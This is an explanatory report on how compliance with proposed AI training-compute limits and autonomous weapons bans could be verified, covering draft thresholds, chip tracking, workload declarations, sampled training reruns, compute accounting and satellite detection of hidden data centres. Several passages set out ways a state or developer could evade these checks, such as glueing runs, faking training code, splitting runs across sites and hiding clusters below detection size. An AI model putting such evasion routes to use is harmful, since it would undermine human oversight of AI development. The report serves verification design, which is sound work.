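# Verifying compliance with AI compute limits and autonomous weapons restrictions after a clear breach

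## The limits, their present legal standing, and what a clear breach is

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Inspectors and intelligence services have done this for nuclear, chemical and missile agreements since the Cold War. Two newer kinds of rule would also need verification. One would cap the computing anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The other would ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

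As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI computing or specifically bans autonomous weapons. The existing material consists of a few draft agreements, technical literature, some national and EU law, the general law of war, and the record of how states responded when others broke older arms agreements.

States first agree on a rule exact enough to check, then inspect the sites and weapons that each party has declared and look for any it has not declared. If they find an apparent violation, they have to prove it, choose a lawful response, carry it out and check that the violation has been remedied. A vague rule undermines every later step because nobody can prove that a party broke it.

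### Why computing power is the thing to limit

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of many billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. Specialised chips run the model on a vast body of data, measure its error, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The result is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is its training compute, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

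"Compute" also refers to the hardware, which engineers rate in FLOP per second or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. This rate is easy to confuse with the total FLOP used in a training run. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a real run gets 40 per cent of that, a rough calculation shows that a thousand chips would reach a total of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, while sixteen chips would need about five years.

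Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are governments' real concern. They use it because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models and because capability is hard for an outsider to check. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their models, and current methods for reading a model's inner workings are not good enough to convince another party.

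The Board gives five reasons why compute is easier to control. Frontier models need it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It sits in large physical clusters that others can detect. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying. Inspectors can count it. Few companies make or own it in quantity, and one, TSMC of Taiwan, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also notes that developers can get round limits by renting data-centre capacity in another country, and that secure verification features on the chips themselves would take years to build and install.

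A bigger weakness of the proxy is that algorithms and training data improve, so a training run of a given size yields a more capable model each year. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that better hardware fits the same compute into a smaller building, and that newer training methods let distant machines work together over slow connections. A limit set at a fixed number of FLOP therefore loosens over time unless the parties keep lowering it.

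### Where the proposals draw the line

From here on, a compute limit means a rule that bans, or requires approval for, training above a stated number of FLOP or holding more than a stated number of chips. Verifying a ban is very different from verifying an approval requirement, because any training run above the threshold breaches a ban, while a run that requires approval is a breach only if it lacked permission or was falsely reported.

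*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft, would limit both training runs and the chips kept outside monitored facilities. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

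Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, licence or monitoring from | Rule on hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of a finished model | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites |
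| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence from 10^18 |

The thresholds of the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Repeating either run would exceed the ban threshold in their draft several times over, but it would stay below even the licensing threshold for training in the other two regimes with licences.

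None of these numbers comes from a measurement of danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Given that uncertainty, they argue for a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They concede that their agreement gives up useful AI capabilities. A reader who thinks the risk is lower will find that sacrifice too great, and no technical study settles that disagreement.

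A lower limit is also harder to verify. By the calculation above, exceeding a limit of 10^24 takes about a thousand H100s running for a month, while exceeding 10^27 takes a hundred thousand running for more than nine months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, so the lower limit guards against more but can be broken at sites too small for satellites to find reliably. This is the reason for the 16-chip rule. A single cluster of 16 chips cannot reach the banned total in any useful time, but it could pass 10^22 in about eighteen days, so the approval requirement would depend a good deal on the honesty of small owners.

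The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on further duties, but may continue training.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, not by a numerical threshold. The Turkish outlet Anews, in an account of the Geneva talks, explains that after a person switches such a weapon on, it selects and attacks a target using sensor data and a stored description of what a target looks like. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. A drone whose pilot picks each target is not autonomous, however sophisticated it is. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, so a limit on large training runs would not cover them.

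The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold the law of war, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that directly target people. The treaty would restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, the ICRC suggested that these restrictions could limit the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons operate, and the situations in which they are used, and could require human supervision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asks for nearly the same treaty, with a ban on systems that people cannot meaningfully control.

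This has the same structure as a compute agreement with a prohibited tier and a regulated one. But the boundary between the tiers depends on words like "unpredictable" and "meaningful", and two honest inspectors can disagree about those in a way they could not about a chip count.

### The law at the end of 2026

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, member states gave a group of government experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

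The conference did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. Anews reported that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The experts can build on elements of a possible text that they had agreed on before the conference.

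Support for going further is broad. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke for a treaty during the conference. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objector can stop a proposal. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Israel also preferred existing law to a new treaty in earlier rounds, but it is not named in the Anews account of the November opposition. Supporters could instead move the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

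The existing law of war requires anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Opponents of a treaty hold that this law is enough. The ICRC replies that a user who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to meet those duties. Because the duties mainly govern how attacks are carried out, an outsider must usually reconstruct an attack to show that someone broke them. A ban on a type of weapon would give inspectors something to examine before anyone fires it.

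The closest the United States and China have come to an agreement on compute, or on AI generally, is a dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. According to the defence journal War on the Rocks, China added in its statement that AI must remain under human control.

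Neither part comes with verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and expressly not as arms control. Even the channel lacks basic terms. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said its value depends on whether the text defines an "incident". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other.

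After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. If Bessent reported the wording accurately, it would also leave out most of what the Geneva talks are about. It would not cover a drone that selects and strikes a single vehicle, which is hardly a major operation, and it would allow a general to launch a thousand such drones, because the general's order would count as human involvement.

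The next round of the dialogue proper was a separate meeting of officials. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave its date as 27 November, and Caixin's 24 November commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed. Either way, the United States and China have not agreed on any compute limit that could be breached.

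### Kinds of breach

These rules do not yet exist, so the examples of breaches below are hypothetical. They assume a compute agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft and a weapons treaty with the two parts the ICRC proposes. A declared facility is a site that its state has reported under the agreement and opened to monitoring. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request.

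| Kind of breach | Compute | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late or false declaration | A state reports 8,000 chips at a site that holds 12,000 | A state reports that an operator approves every strike, although the weapon has a mode without approval |
| Refused access | Guards turn away a challenge inspection at a data centre | A ministry withholds the control software and attack records of a drone |
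| Exceeding the limit | A developer with approval for 5 × 10^23 FLOP lets the run continue past 10^24 | A weapon cleared for one hour over one area hunts for three hours beyond it |
| Deliberate concealment | A state runs a thousand chips in a warehouse with disguised cooling and power supply | A manufacturer hides the autonomous mode in code that a wartime update switches on |
| Prohibited use | Chips that a site declared for running finished models train a new one | A unit sends out a system that selects people as its targets |

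These kinds of breach overlap in practice. The disguised warehouse is also an undeclared site, and if training there goes on long enough, it breaches the ban as well. Separating them is still useful because they differ in what they reveal about intent. A late report may be due to a slow ministry, and a run can exceed its approved total through bad planning, but disguising a cooling system is deliberate. Refused access is harder to interpret, because a state may be hiding a violation or protecting an unrelated military secret, and the two look alike from outside.

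Two of the weapons examples could already be unlawful. A system that attacks people without telling soldiers from civilians would violate the law of war in most settings. An attack outside the area its commanders had cleared might also violate it if they had neglected precautions. The remaining examples would break only proposed rules.

### When a breach is clear

A clear breach is a violation shown by evidence that leaves no serious doubt, whether or not the violator admits it. Three other situations are easily mistaken for a clear breach.

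A breach is only suspected as long as the evidence also fits an innocent explanation. Suppose satellites and electricity records reveal a building that draws 10 megawatts day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills show the same steady load, and the US energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Weapons present the same problem when a drone continues its attack after jamming has cut its radio link. The drone may have chosen the target itself, or it may have been flying to coordinates that a soldier entered beforehand.

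States can disagree about the facts or about what the rule means. A state might accept that its chips performed 3 × 10^24 operations but maintain that these belonged to five separate experiments, each under the limit. More inspection could establish how the experiments were connected, but not whether connected experiments count as one run. A commander who marked out a target zone an hour before a strike may call that human control. It is not under the definition given here, because the weapon then selected its target within the zone, but a treaty with looser wording would let him argue that it was. Careful drafting prevents some of these disputes.

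An admission settles that a breach happened but may not reveal its full extent. If a government is caught with one undeclared data centre and is hiding a second, it has a motive to confess to the first and call the omission a clerical error. So inspectors keep checking after a confession, and they need their own evidence of how large the breach was.

A denial does not by itself turn a clear breach into a disputed one. If inspectors count 5,000 unregistered chips in a hall, the power records match months of continuous training, and the operator's logs show a single run past 10^24 FLOP, the owner's denial matters only when it comes with an explanation that the evidence doesn't rule out. "No serious doubt" is less than certainty, and the parties will quarrel over who gets to apply the standard, which is more a question about institutions than about the definition.

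A clear breach is also not necessarily a serious one. A declaration that arrives three weeks late is a clear breach but barely matters, while a hidden run at a hundred times the limit would matter enormously but might stay in doubt for years. In treaty law, a violation serious enough to let other parties suspend or end the treaty is called a material breach. Establishing that a breach is clear does not settle how to respond to it, a question the American strategist Fred Iklé raised in 1961. Koopmanschap and Barten address detection and expressly leave the response open.

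Clear findings will be easier to reach for compute than for weapons. Inspectors can count chips to see whether there are more than the limit allows, and a second team can repeat the count. An autonomous weapon may differ from a permitted one only in its software, which its owner can change before anyone inspects it. After strikes with the AI-enabled systems already in use, publicly available information does not always show how far a human took part, according to Anews. A state could therefore use a forbidden weapon openly and leave observers unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

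## Checking declared data centres against a compute limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification of a compute agreement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored data centres follow the rules, including any ban on training certain models; ensuring that every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored data centre; and finding hidden capacity, such as chips that a state never declared. They expect monitoring and chip tracking to keep working as compute limits are lowered, and the search for hidden sites to fail first. That search relies on sources such as satellite images and informants. Monitoring and tracking deal with chips that inspectors can already locate, so they mostly require access to factories and data centres.

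No state runs such a regime for AI chips. The evidence is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and a set of technical studies. The most detailed study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not gone through peer review when it appeared.

### Declaring sites and chips

Under the draft agreement, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. It would then submit a register listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger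 data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

States would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Without that rule, an owner could report working chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.

Inspectors can check a register without new technology, by walking through the halls and comparing serial numbers. A match confirms that the listed chips exist and are in the right place, but this check can't detect chips that the state left off the list. Moving the chips may take longer than the draft allows, since Scher and colleagues concede that some sites would first have to build more capacity. They also consider a staged version that would cover sites with over 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with over 10,000 within the next thirty. This would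 match the pace at which inspectors can work, but it would give the owners of smaller sites longer to hide their chips.

The 16-chip line comes with a calculation. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s train at 50 per cent of their peak speed in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 and lets the chip work faster. They find that the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. The speed of each chip follows from these figures:

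7.3 days × 86,400 seconds = 630,720 seconds

10^22 FLOP ÷ (16 chips × 630,720 seconds) ≈ 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip

If that is half the peak, the peak is about 2 × 10^15, or twice the 989 × 10^12 that the draft gives for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A hundred times as many operations at the same speed takes 730 days, or two years. The earlier estimates of eighteen days and about five years were longer because they assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent of the peak. A developer who switches to 8 bits can't count each operation as half, because the draft counts operations in the format used whenever that gives the higher total.

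The exemption for small clusters looks fairly safe against new training runs over the limit, which would take 16 chips two years, but it leaves a real gap in the draft's ban on further training of a finished model above 10^23 FLOP. The same chips would reach that in 73 days, and anyone can download the weights of many capable models. Scher and colleagues say the exemption threshold may have to come down, perhaps to eight chips, which would double the time to 146 days.

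Owners could also try to pool several small clusters, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. It also caps the chips' combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes, equal to that of 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a large model over many exempt clusters.

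### Following new chips from the factory

Chip tracking is feasible mainly because few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point to three bottlenecks besides TSMC's dominance in making the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. No other company matches TSMC's scale in the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. According to Scher and colleagues, probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips.

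Under the draft, monitoring would begin at the plants that make the processors and memory, and follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly into servers until their installation in a declared facility. Inspectors could distinguish AI chips from phone chips made in the same plants because AI chips have large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. A plant whose output nobody can track would have to stop making AI chips.

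Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of the agreement's executive council, initially the United States and China. A state could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and keep producing chips after it left, whereas chips it had bought would be useful for only a few years. For the same reason, the council could cap annual chip production.

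Baker and colleagues propose that, from manufacture to destruction, inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If 1,000 chips were missing from a register of one million, inspectors who chose 3,000 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that was missing (1 − 0.999^3000). Those 1,000 chips would be about enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. If only 100 chips were missing, the chance would drop to 26 per cent. The check also depends on identifiers that are hard to forge, since someone who diverted a chip could otherwise put its number on a cheaper one.

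Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking would be enough today because, in the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. They consider only technical feasibility, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. For example, Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would probably need a special arrangement, and China's growing chip industry would have to admit inspectors too.

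Tracking also weakens somewhat as limits fall, because a violator can exceed a lower limit by diverting fewer chips in transit. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, but secret production could become a risk if less advanced chips become good enough for a violation. Chips sold before the agreement are a more immediate problem because they have no unbroken custody record. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps reconstruct the locations and owners of many of them.

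### Monitoring the chips in use

A correct chip count does not show what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access, helped by tamper-proof cameras and by measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors and cameras can confirm that nobody removes or adds chips or rewires the cluster. The measurements are meant to show whether a rack is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, which inspectors and cameras can't see. Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, which Scher and colleagues admit other members might find unfair.

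Baker and colleagues distinguish between monitoring on the chip and monitoring from outside it. On-chip monitoring relies on secure boot, which makes a chip start only with approved software. That software could record which code and data went into a model and sign the record cryptographically. The signed record would be the most direct evidence available, because the chip handles the computation itself.

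Evidence from a chip's built-in security features would also come from a device that the suspect owns and that a company in the suspect's country may have designed. Such features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study by Aarne and others, expect mechanisms that can withstand attacks by a state to take two to five years to develop. They think retrofitting chips could take one to two years if inspectors are already tracking them.

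Outside the chip, a verifier could install sensors for electricity and temperature, and network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines. These devices fit existing hardware, and both sides can take some of them apart to look for hidden functions. But traffic between servers runs at around 100 gigabytes per second, so a tap that recorded all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would therefore keep random samples of the data, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. If the traffic between chips were encrypted, the samples would be useless unless the owner shared the keys.

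Electricity use is easier to measure but harder to interpret. A power meter shows that chips are active, but the verifier also has to know what they are doing to calculate how many FLOP they perform. A chip may perform anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical maximum number of operations, depending on the job and how well engineers have programmed it.

### Declaring workloads and rerunning a sample

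The operator therefore has to declare what the chips did. Before a training run that needs approval, the draft agreement requires the state to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare more broadly how they used their large clusters, including any finished models they ran. For a training run, the declaration would include snapshots of the model's weights taken at intervals.

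A verifier can use these snapshots to test the declaration. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced this approach to the arms-control literature by adapting a technique called proof of learning. Chips securely log values from the training run as it proceeds, so the developer cannot alter the record later. The verifier then picks two neighbouring snapshots at random, loads the earlier one, repeats the declared training steps and compares the result with the later one. If they differ by more than the small variations that hardware normally produces, the declaration is false.

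Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the verifier supplies and operates in a room that the inspected state guards. The cluster can receive the state's model and data but can send out little more than a pass or fail result.

Rerunning a fairly small sample of the declared work can be enough to catch an operator that has falsified a lot of it. Suppose the verifier divides the work into segments and gives each the same independent chance *s* of being rerun. If *k* segments are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

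| Share of segments rerun | 1 false segment | 10 false | 50 false | 100 false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Rerunning 5 per cent of a 5 × 10^23 FLOP training run would take only 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about eighteen days on 16 H100s at the FP8 speed calculated above.

Rerunning a sample of training segments is least likely to expose cheating when only one segment is false, and an operator can arrange this. Baker and colleagues describe "glueing", in which an operator joins parts of two different training runs and presents them as one. Only the segment containing the join fails to reproduce, so a verifier who reruns 5 per cent of segments has a 5 per cent chance of noticing. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that need little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for an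 abrupt jump in the weights.

A rerun may also miss a false segment. A dishonest developer could write "training" code that simply copies precomputed weights out of the data file, and the rerun would then reproduce the declared result although no such training took place. Choi and colleagues proposed several defences in 2023, which Baker and colleagues describe. The verifier can require a random starting point and a random order for the training data, so that the developer cannot choose either to suit a forgery. It can also test whether each snapshot has memorised the data that the model supposedly saw last. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments, and nobody has proved that they would stop new kinds of attack. If a rerun exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of ten false segments at a 10 per cent sampling rate would fall from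 65 to 40 per cent.

Rerunning can test only what the operator declares. An operator could honestly declare one training run and leave out another on the same chips. Baker and colleagues propose catching this with compute accounting, which compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken.

Suppose 1,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares one training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50 per cent of peak speed, that run needs about 281,000 chip-hours. The other 439,000 chip-hours would be enough for another 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the operator used them on the same model, that model's training compute has passed 10^24 FLOP.

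If an honest operator gets only 30 per cent of peak speed, the meters show 468,000 active chip-hours for the same run, and a verifier who assumes 50 per cent cannot explain 187,000 of them. A cheat could claim the same inefficiency and use those hours for another 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the efficiency that the verifier assumes, and comparing the power pattern with the one that the declared job should produce, but they still expect a margin of error. Compute accounting is therefore suited to an agreement that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction of compute, though in a very large data centre that fraction may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

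Staff who work on a model can also check the declaration. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier, where each can read the parts of the declaration that concern their work. If all visits are the same length, the employer cannot tell who reported something. States could introduce this quickly, but it would work less well against a small, loyal team, and teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

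Baker and colleagues found in July 2025 that the technical methods were not ready. They thought a determined state could probably get round both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until research made substantial progress. Other proposals combine similar measures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) includes inspectors, cameras, cryptographic proof of training and offline licensing, under which a chip stops working normally unless it regularly receives a new permit.

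*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two governments might accept from each other. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. Like Baker and colleagues sixteen months earlier, Shih, Song and colleagues report that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They call for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

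### Telling training from running a model

Most of these checks would be unnecessary if inspectors could see whether a cluster was training a model. Running a finished model, called inference, leaves its weights unchanged and would remain legal under the draft agreement. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, because chips constantly exchange updates to the weights during training. Scher and colleagues therefore propose connecting some clusters with slow cables, so that those clusters could run models for customers but not train them.

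Power and traffic patterns also differ between training and inference. Baker and colleagues consider classifying workloads this way useful but too coarse to verify compliance by itself. It may show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether that model is approved. AI chips can also run non-AI work, such as physics simulations. The operator could move that work to ordinary processors, or the verifier could rerun samples of it. Baker and colleagues also suggest the simpler test of whether the claimed use is plausible. For example, they would look more closely at a large AI company that claimed to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather modelling.

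Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computing, so for long stretches of a training run a cluster may look as if it is serving customers. An operator could also generate the attempts at one site, declare that work as ordinary use, and update the weights at another.

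Training on data that the model produces as it learns also weakens the tests on snapshots, because the verifier can't fix a random order for that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data instead, but only as a possibility.

The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether operations used to generate attempts count towards the limit. Suppose a developer further trains a finished model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, 90 per cent of which is used to generate attempts. The run is at twice the legal maximum of 10^23 FLOP if everything counts, but at a fifth of it if only the weight updates count. Inspectors could not resolve this even with perfect logs, so the parties would have to settle it in the text.

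As developers learn to do distributed training over slow connections, slow cables stop being proof that a cluster can only run finished models. The draft would ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, but some of these methods already exist, so the ban would at best slow this development.

A developer could also spread one run over several declared sites. If ten data centres each report a separate run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, all ten are within the limit, but if they are training one model, the total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors at any one site might find nothing wrong, so the verifier has to compare code, data and snapshots across all of them. To catch violations split between declared and undeclared computing, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the real limit. That threshold would not catch a run divided among ten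 sites.

### Switching off what nobody can verify

If the methods above can't provide enough assurance about a cluster, the draft requires its owner to power it off. Inspectors or approved devices then confirm that it stays off. This step is the most dependable and needs the least new technology, because chips can't train anything without power. It is the basis for much of Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in monitoring. Since all the chips are in known buildings, an operator can cut power to each building from a single point.

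Switching the chips off also stops everything else they were doing. If monitoring methods stay as immature as they were in 2025, enforcing the rule strictly could shut down a large part of the world's AI services, and governments would face heavy pressure to accept weaker assurance. Better monitoring would therefore mainly allow more chips to stay on.

Chips in a data centre that has been switched off also remain usable. For a large data centre, this could make the breakout time, the arms-control term for the time between starting a forbidden activity and achieving its result, very short. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP about seven hours after a restart. A state that expelled inspectors in the evening could therefore have an illegal model by the next morning, if it had the code and data ready and the hardware restarted without trouble.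 Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips to lengthen the breakout time, but did not think the gain clearly justified losing the chips' legitimate uses.

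## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

Inspectors can meter, audit or switch off a cluster only if they know it exists. A state that wanted to break a compute limit could leave some chips off its register, and the other parties would have to find them from outside its territory. The usual tools for this are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which arms controllers call national technical means. Sales records, customs data and informants can add to what these tools show.

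The published evidence on AI chips comes almost entirely from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from it that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW), and that detection becomes much harder below that. They can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

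A violator could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP at a site smaller than this. The table extends the earlier estimates to sites of other sizes, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of chillers or cooling towers | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
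| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 790 years |

### Satellite images of cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 10 MW site has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. It usually does this with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips themselves would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside a building that small stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that in the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

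The cooling equipment of a 1 MW cluster looks like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW cluster fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside of the building, and the suspected state can close its airspace to them.

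The 10 MW figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of the program on sites already known to be data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish a failure rate. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point at which the program starts to fail could be well under 10 MW. And a high recognition rate is not enough for a search. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, searching a million would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter and acknowledge that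 their threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Analysts at Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on AI computing, examine the images. They look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data-centre database. They also estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. For a Google site in Omaha, they calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

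Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. After a newspaper reported the county, Epoch's analysts found some of these data centres in Mississippi by comparing them with Amazon buildings they already knew in Indiana. Analysts looking for a secret site would have no newspaper report to start from and probably no familiar design to compare it with. Epoch expects cooling without visible equipment to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

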